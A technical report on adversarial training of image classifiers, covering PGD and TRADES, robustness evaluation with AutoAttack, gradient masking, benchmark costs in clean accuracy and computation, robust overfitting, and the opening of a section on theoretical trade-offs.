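# Adversarial training of image classifiers and its effects on accuracy, gradients and learned representations

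## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered a picture to fool it. During training, the software searches for the change to each image, within a small limit, that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. Researchers developed the method as a defence, and it remains the standard one among defences without a mathematical guarantee. Robust models, or classifiers trained this way, recognise fewer ordinary photographs than standard models do, and their gradients and internal features often look more like the objects in the picture. Some researchers take this resemblance as a sign that robust models are easier to interpret, but images of the gradients and features may look better without the models being any easier to understand.

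The classifiers in this report are neural networks. A network takes in an image as a long list of numbers, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights (the numbers used in the arithmetic, often many millions of them) to lower a loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

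### Small alterations and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known one, in which GoogLeNet, an image network, correctly classifies a photograph of a panda. When a faint pattern that looks like noise is added to the photograph, the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence, though a person sees no difference.

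Such failures are common. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that gave adversarial training its present form, describes a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack. The attack had a generous limit, as it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white.

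A norm measures the size of an alteration to an image, and most work in this field uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm.

Image files usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The same limit applies separately to every value in the image, and all of them can change at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values.

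The ℓ2 norm instead limits the combined size of the changes to all the values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, or change every value by about 2.3 levels. This makes budgets in the two norms hard to compare. An alteration that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 budget.

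Researchers pick budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) call defending within such a limit a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and expect that a real attacker would do something no norm describes well.

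### Input gradients, saliency maps and representations

To use a budget well, an attacker has to know which way to push each value. Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2+x_3-1),\qquad \text{cat score}=3h_1+4h_2$$

For this image, h₁ is 1.4, h₂ is 0 and the cat score is 4.2. The pair (1.4, 0) is the image's representation. A representation is the vector of activations in a layer, which is the last layer before the classification output unless stated otherwise. In ResNet-50, a common image network, that vector has 2,048 entries.

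The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to each input value. A small increase in the first pixel raises the cat score by six times as much, and a small increase in the second lowers it by three times as much. The third pixel has no effect because h₂ is zero and stays at zero when that pixel changes slightly. The input gradient of the score is therefore (6, −3, 0). A saliency map is an image meant to show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. A common method draws the size of each pixel's gradient as brightness, so here the first pixel would be bright, the second would be half as bright, and the third would be black.

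An input gradient describes how the network responds to very small changes in one particular image, so the map can change from one image to another. In the toy example, if the second pixel had the value 0.9, the unit h₂ would be active and the gradient would be (6, 1, 4). The black pixel would then be the second brightest in the map.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, an attacker can lower the cat score most by subtracting 0.03 from the first pixel and adding 0.03 to the second. Only the signs of the gradient matter for this choice, because each pixel can change by up to 0.03 regardless of the others. The score falls by 0.03 × (6 + 3) = 0.27, a small drop from 4.2. But the contributions add up over the whole image, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values that the attacker can change.

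### The objective and the algorithm

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image with its worst permitted version:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, f the network and L the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the alteration within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer solves the outer minimization by looking for weights that keep even that loss small. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no permitted alteration could fool the network on it.

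Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

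Π denotes projection to the nearest permitted point, and α is the step size. The method is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Adversarial training runs as follows for each batch of images.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
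3. Put back at the limit any value that has moved farther than ε from the original, and keep all values within the valid range from black to white.
4. Repeat the two previous steps a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images and change the weights to lower it, as in standard training.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose that a red value starts at 120, so that it may range from 112 to 128, and that the random start puts it at 125. With made-up gradient signs, its path could look like this:

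| Step | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 4 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 5 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 6 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | + | 128 | 128 |

The projection acts at steps 2 and 3, where the value would otherwise leave its range. The gradient's sign can change at step 4 because the gradient depends on the whole image, and the other 3,071 values have changed by then. The budget would let a value that starts at 251 reach 259, but pixel values are also capped at 255.

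For an ℓ2 budget, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, compute the step by scaling the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. If the total perturbation is longer than ε, they shrink it to length ε.

The weight update uses only the altered images. It is not obvious that this should work, because the worst alteration changes whenever the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with units like the max(0, ·) above are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the procedure therefore rests on experiments, in which Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

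Adversarial training with PGD depends on PGD being a strong enough attack. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectures that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. When large alterations are allowed, FGSM, which takes a single large step, is a poor substitute for PGD in training. The network overfits to the narrow set of FGSM images and gains no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be big enough, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

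Kannan and colleagues credit the random start with part of the method's success, since earlier training with iterative attacks that began at the image itself had not produced general robustness. They also estimate that adversarial training takes roughly the standard training time multiplied by the number of attack steps, because each step needs a full backward pass through the network. Goodwin and colleagues' measurements on two graphics processors are consistent with this. A CIFAR-10 network took 1.2 hours to train normally and 9.1 hours with seven-step PGD, and the times on a reduced version of ImageNet were 17.7 and 127.5 hours. Fewer steps can suffice when the allowed perturbation is smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four ImageNet models that had all been trained with three steps at 4/255.

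### TRADES, a variant with two terms

The min-max objective mixes two demands. A network can fail on an attacked image because it never recognised the original, or because it recognised the original and then changed its mind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two. The error rate under attack is exactly the error rate on clean images plus the share of images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the border where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

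$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the network's output on the altered image x′ differs from its output on the unaltered image. Because the second term does not use the label y, it favours stable outputs whether or not they are correct, and it can be computed on unlabelled images.

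The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack when 1/λ was 0.1. At a weight of 1 they got 87.0% and 44.7%, and at 5 they got 81.7% and 50.6%. TRADES is therefore useful for research on the side effects of adversarial training, because changing this one weight can take a network from nearly standard to strongly robust. TRADES also uses PGD to find x′, but it starts from x plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the second term is zero.

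### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

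True robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Computing it exactly is intractable, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that the image is robust, because a better one might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

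A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the classifier's prediction. Certificates give a lower bound on accuracy under attack, often a very loose one, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds can nearly meet. For one digit classifier trained for certification, the proven lower bound is 93.32%, and the strongest attack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left accuracy at 93.96%. The gap has been much wider for natural photographs at the usual budgets, which is why most of the literature uses attacks.

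Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Gradient masking means that the model has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them. Some defences contained operations without a proper derivative. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed each time it was computed, or used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

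Thermometer encoding is a defence that seemed robust because attackers could not get useful gradients from it. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, like marks on a thermometer, so a small change in the pixel either flips a digit or does nothing, and the derivative is useless. Its inventors reported about 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth function in the backward pass to approximate the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

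They completely broke six of the seven masked defences and partly broke the last. They also listed symptoms for others to check:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A much larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one fails to reach 100% success.

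Adversarial training had none of these symptoms. The CIFAR-10 model was 47% accurate under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the original claims. This is a large part of why later work on gradients and representations uses adversarially trained networks, since a model that merely hides its gradients would be a poor choice for studying them.

Gradient masking and weak tests can both arise by accident. Croce and Hein found two faults in PGD: its fixed step size is seldom the right one, and the cross-entropy loss can go flat. When a network's scores are very large, the softmax gives a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. On one such CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, and to 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

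AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when all the class scores are scaled by the same factor. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The user has nothing to tune, so researchers testing their own defenses have less room to choose weak settings.

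Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, to test 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The figures for established methods fell only slightly, from 47.0% to 44.0% for a model from Mądry's group and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES.

RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test, and the field probably needed a common test more than anything else. The benchmark excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an inner optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable for them. It also accepts attacks designed for a particular model, and reports the lower accuracy if such an attack is stronger than AutoAttack. Plain PGD still overestimates the robustness of current models. On the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a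 robust ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues used in 2026 has an accuracy of 46.5% under 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

The accuracy measured under AutoAttack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Adversarial training can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with testing software, cites a finding that TRADES does so under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and λ. Calling a model robust therefore means that it has withstood the attacks tried so far, which is good evidence when those attacks are many and varied.

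Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide images on which the network is easier to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted deliberately mislabelled images in the training set, then tried to push the network's answer on them back to the true label. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they succeeded for 91% of the planted images that the network had learned, whereas an ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because the network had to memorise the wrong labels against the evidence of many similar images, so its answers on the planted images should be easy to change back. Still, a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 doesn't show which images make up the other 40%, or how small a perturbation would be enough to change the network's answer on them.

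### Kinds of evidence about the side effects

Benchmarks compare clean and robust accuracy across many models, but published models differ in size, training data and recipe at once, so a gap between two of them rarely has one clear cause. Theorems identify causes exactly, but only for data and networks far simpler than photographs and ResNets. Controlled experiments fall between the two. Researchers train real networks that differ in only one respect, such as the perturbation budget, and examine what changed inside them. None of these methods can establish that a network sees what a person sees. For that, researchers need data from volunteers who label the same images as the model, and from monkeys whose neurons are recorded while they view those images.

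## Benchmark measurements of what robustness costs

Robust models for CIFAR-10 have improved in both robust and clean accuracy since the first PGD-trained networks. The table shows this progress at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. Each robust accuracy is the lowest recorded for that model, in most cases from AutoAttack. WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design.

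| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Extra photographs, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 50 million generated images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
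| 300 million generated images, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The first robust network was 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the standard network, while the 2024 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate. The smaller gap understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the leader is a far bigger network and was trained on 300 million extra generated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's robust models with standard ones, reports that the best standard CIFAR-10 models reach 99.5%. The leader is 5.8 points below that. A fair comparison would use a standard WideResNet-94-16 trained on the same generated images, but the leaderboard doesn't have one.

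Small differences among the top benchmark scores deserve some suspicion. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies trained robust networks by suppressing small variations of each feature around its mean. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time. A later attack used a smooth approximation of the suppression step, the same method that broke thermometer encoding, and reduced accuracy to 68.94%, below the unmodified network's score. The same modification raised the current leader's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, and a similar attack reduced it to 73.10%.

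### ImageNet, with standard models for comparison

ImageNet allows a better comparison, because Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robust versions of many architectures and tested them beside standard versions in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Reznik and colleagues later compared four of these robust networks, all trained at 4/255, with human volunteers. Two of them, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. The other two, ViT-B and Swin-L, are transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate.

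| Network | Standard, clean (%) | Robust, clean (%) | Loss (points) | Robust, clean, 1,000 images (%) | Robust, AutoAttack, 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 73.4 | 2.4 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 78.1 | 6.2 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 86.3 | 78.7 | 7.6 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The first three columns come from Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet's validation set. The last two come from a random sample of 1,000 of those images, since AutoAttack is too slow to run on the full set for every model.

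The 2.4-point loss for ViT-B is too small because its standard version is weak. Vision transformers learn poorly from ImageNet alone without a careful training recipe, and the same architecture reaches 83.6% if it first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The loss is 10.2 points against that version, though it had a training stage that the robust model lacked. The Swin-L loss is too large because its standard version first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. The smaller Swin-B has a standard version without this advantage, which scores 83.4% compared with 76.8% for the robust version, a loss of 6.6 points. For a large modern network at 4/255, six or seven points is probably the best single estimate of the loss.

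Larger networks lose less accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' results, the drop is 9.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ResNet-101 and 5.8 for ResNet-152. For the three sizes of ConvNeXt, from smallest to largest, it is 7.1, 6.7 and 6.2 points. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, because the boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole box of permitted alterations around each image, not just the image itself.

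With a sample of 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 60% has a margin of sampling error of about three points either way. The same Swin-L has 78.92% clean and 59.56% robust accuracy in the public tables of Croce and colleagues, compared with 79.7% and 62.3% on the sample. Comparisons between the four networks are more reliable because all four were tested on the same images. The ImageNet leader in the public tables in May 2026 was another Swin-L, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, practically tied with the first.

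Bunzel matched almost the whole leaderboard in this way. The mean losses in accuracy below are for models whose exact architecture has a published standard accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Models with an exact match | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 |

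CIFAR-100 has the same number of small images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes instead of 10. Its large drop in accuracy suggests that robustness reduces accuracy more when classes are similar and each has few examples, although this evidence comes from only ten models. Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match exactly or approximately to a standard counterpart, only two were more accurate than that counterpart, each by 0.4 points.

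These averages are rough because the standard accuracies come from other papers, with other training recipes, and the robust models span six years of changing methods. The 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 also include four that lost standard accuracy without becoming robust, keeping less than 2% accuracy under attack.

### The cost in computing time

Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update requires one more of each. An update with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 passes in each direction, compared with one in standard training. With seven steps, that is eight times as many passes, a slightly larger factor than the slowdown Goodwin and colleagues measured.

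Three of the ImageNet networks in the earlier table trained for 300 epochs. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so standard training for 300 epochs takes about 384 million forward and backward passes, counting one per image per epoch. Adding three attack steps per image raises the total to about 1.5 billion.

Several groups have tried to avoid this extra computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) used one backward pass to compute both the input gradient and the weight gradient. They updated the image and the weights together, and repeated this several times on the same batch. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) makes most of its attack steps by recomputing only the first layer. On the WideResNet-34-10, RobustBench lists 41.47% robust accuracy for the first method and 44.83% for the second, compared with 44.04% for full PGD training. These methods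 can therefore save computation with almost no loss of robust accuracy, at least compared with the early form of PGD training.

Adversarial training takes the least computation with a single FGSM step, which needs only two passes per update. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived this method by starting the step from a random point within the perturbation budget. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 45% accurate under PGD. It later scored 43.21% under AutoAttack and 83.34% on clean images.

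One-step adversarial training with FGSM can fail without warning, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD may climb for many epochs (passes over the training set) and then drop to nearly zero within one, while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. FGSM relies on the loss rising roughly linearly from the starting point to the edge of the permitted box. The network can instead lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that it peaks partway along and dips at the edge. FGSM's single step then passes over the peak and ends in the dip, so the network trains on images that are no longer difficult. PGD still finds the peak because it takes smaller steps.

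Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that training with a random start still fails, but only at larger perturbation budgets. They added a penalty that keeps the input gradient pointing in a similar direction across the box. Their CIFAR-10 model reaches 79.84% clean accuracy and 43.93% robust accuracy. Compared with the six-minute network, which has the same architecture, its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower and its robust accuracy 0.7 points higher, and training is far less likely to collapse.

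Faster adversarial training on ImageNet reduces accuracy more than slower training does. In the list by Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with a fast method has 55.62% clean accuracy and 26.24% robust accuracy, while one trained with a slower method has 64.02% and 34.96%. A standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Training against a multi-step attack has a problem that develops more slowly. In standard training, a large network can usually fit its training set perfectly without losing much test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that this does not hold for robust accuracy. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked accuracy on attacked test images. It reached 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates),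 then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They saw the same pattern on four datasets and in both common norms.

The simple remedy is to stop training when performance on held-out images peaks. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improvements that other papers had claimed over PGD training, including those of TRADES. This makes older comparisons hard to trust, because a new method could score higher merely because its training stopped at a better point. Their own result also fell under a stronger attack, from the 58% robust accuracy they reported for their largest network to the 53.42% listed by Croce and colleagues.

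Making the training images harder to memorise also tends to help. Liu and colleagues tested this on Swin-S, a smaller relative of Swin-L, adding one technique at a time. The plain recipe gave 73.9% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy. Random image distortions, such as shearing and contrast changes, raised these to 74.5% and 49.7%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, made the largest difference, raising the scores to 76.4% and 54.9%. Softening the labels and averaging the weights brought them to 76.6% and 55.6%.

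Clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 6.9 with the same network and the same budget, so the two do not trade off at a fixed rate. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from robustness comes from a poor training recipe. A fair estimate of the loss has to use a good recipe for both the standard and the robust model.

### More data, and a predicted ceiling

Additional training data has raised the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy more than new training objectives have. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs. According to RobustBench, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

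Generated images also work. A diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images, can generate as many new images as needed after training only on CIFAR-10.

| Extra images for WideResNet-70-16 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million generated, 2021 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million generated, 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million generated, newer diffusion model, 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

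Increasing the number of generated images from one million to 100 million added two points of robustness. Using 50 million images from a better generator added another 4.6 points, as well as 4.5 points of clean accuracy. The papers behind these rows differ in other training details, but image quality seems to matter more than quantity. Images generated from CIFAR-10 can teach a network more than CIFAR-10 alone. A likely reason is that a network that sees each image only a few times can't memorise how to resist attacks on it, so robust overfitting is less likely.

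In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far this can go by fitting curves that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. The curves showed that earlier record holders had used compute inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, the group beat the previous record with 20% less training compute. Their best model holds the leading score of 73.71%.

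The same curves flatten out near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. As a check, the group showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In 32 × 32 pixel images, a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what the image shows, making the original label wrong. If this is correct, about ten of the 26 points that the leading model still loses under attack are due to flaws in the benchmark. However, the human test was small, and the 90% ceiling is extrapolated from models well below it.

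Robust accuracy on ImageNet can still rise. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify the computation required as the main obstacle, which they overcame by doing most of the training with smaller images and weaker attacks. They trained a very large vision transformer on more than a billion web images and beat the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. That puts the best known robust accuracy at about 71%, far above anything on the ImageNet list of Croce and colleagues. That list is getting old, since its newest models, as Bunzel notes, date from 2024.

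### Some classes lose more than others

An average accuracy loss of seven points can include a much larger loss on individual classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, split the results of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by class. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, yet the network recognised 93% of clean car images and only 65% of clean cat images. Under PGD at 8/255, it recognised 67% of cars and 17% of cats. The standard network had no comparable gap.

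Cats are hard for every CIFAR-10 model to classify because they look like dogs at this resolution. Adversarial training makes them harder because it requires the same margin around every image. Two classes may be too close together to fit that margin, and the network then trades accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. Someone who needs a classifier for a few particular classes should check the accuracy on those classes before relying on the average.

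### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained standard and robust networks on training sets of increasing size. When the training set was small, the robust networks were more accurate on clean test images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the standard networks overtook them.

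With little data, a standard network can learn accidental patterns. The attack removes many of these by varying each image, as other forms of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) do. With plenty of data, the accidental patterns average out without the attack, but the robust network must still ignore patterns that predict the label and that an attacker could reverse. This is consistent with the results from generated images, because more data help a robust network but, up to a point, help a standard network more.

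AdvProp improves accuracy on full ImageNet by normalising clean and altered images separately during training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation was behind the accuracy loss usually seen with adversarial training. Most convolutional networks use this operation to rescale each layer's activations by their mean and spread over the current batch. Altered images produce activations with a different mean and spread from clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch suit neither. AdvProp trains on both kinds of image but gives each its own normalisation layers, while all other weights are shared. At test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

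AdvProp raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong convolutional network of the time, by 0.7 points. It brought larger gains on harder test sets, including 6.5 points on images with noise, blur and bad weather. AdvProp uses attacks to improve ordinary accuracy and doesn't aim to withstand them at test time, so it doesn't eliminate the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. Its results show that adversarial images contain information useful for ordinary recognition, and that at least part of the usual loss comes from using the same normalisation for clean and adversarial images.

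### Budgets, other alterations and causes

A leaderboard ranks models at one perturbation budget in one norm, and a different budget can reverse the order. Liu and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 models, one trained at a budget of 4/255 and the other at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, the first was more robust at 4/255 (46.7% accuracy to 41.0%), but the second was more robust at 8/255. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead of quoting a single figure.

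Models that are robust to small worst-case changes can also do poorly on foggy images. On 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues found that a standard model recognised 74.4%, while three robust models recognised 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, however, as they report that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions. But on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that most robust models did worse than standard ones across ten clean and shifted test sets taken together. On photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 9.1%. The exceptions were sets of drawings, sketches and restyled images, on which the robust models often did better.

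Combining clean and robust accuracy into one number also hides part of the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which tries to reduce the trade-off, ranks methods by the mean of the two accuracies. In the public tables for CIFAR-100, a combination of a standard and a robust network scores 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust, for a mean of 62.0%. The most robust single network scores 75.22% and 42.66%, for a mean of 58.9%. Which is better depends on how likely attacks are, and ranking by the mean amounts to assuming that half of all images will be attacked.

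A leaderboard also can't show where the loss comes from. Swin-L is 20 points more robust than ResNet-101 in the ImageNet table, but it is also four times as large, and Reznik and colleagues note that it was trained for longer, with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. The gains from better recipes and more data show that much of the early loss was avoidable, but not whether even more data and a larger network would remove the rest or whether some of it is inherent in the task.

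## Theorems on whether accuracy must fall

For some data, a classifier must lose accuracy to resist attacks. Tsipras and colleagues proved this by constructing an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack, however much training data is available. Other theorists attribute the loss to small datasets, small networks or poor training methods, all of which researchers could in principle improve. Theorists disagree about which of these explanations applies to photographs.

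### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

In this task the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Take d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that predicts its sign has a clean accuracy of about 99.87%.

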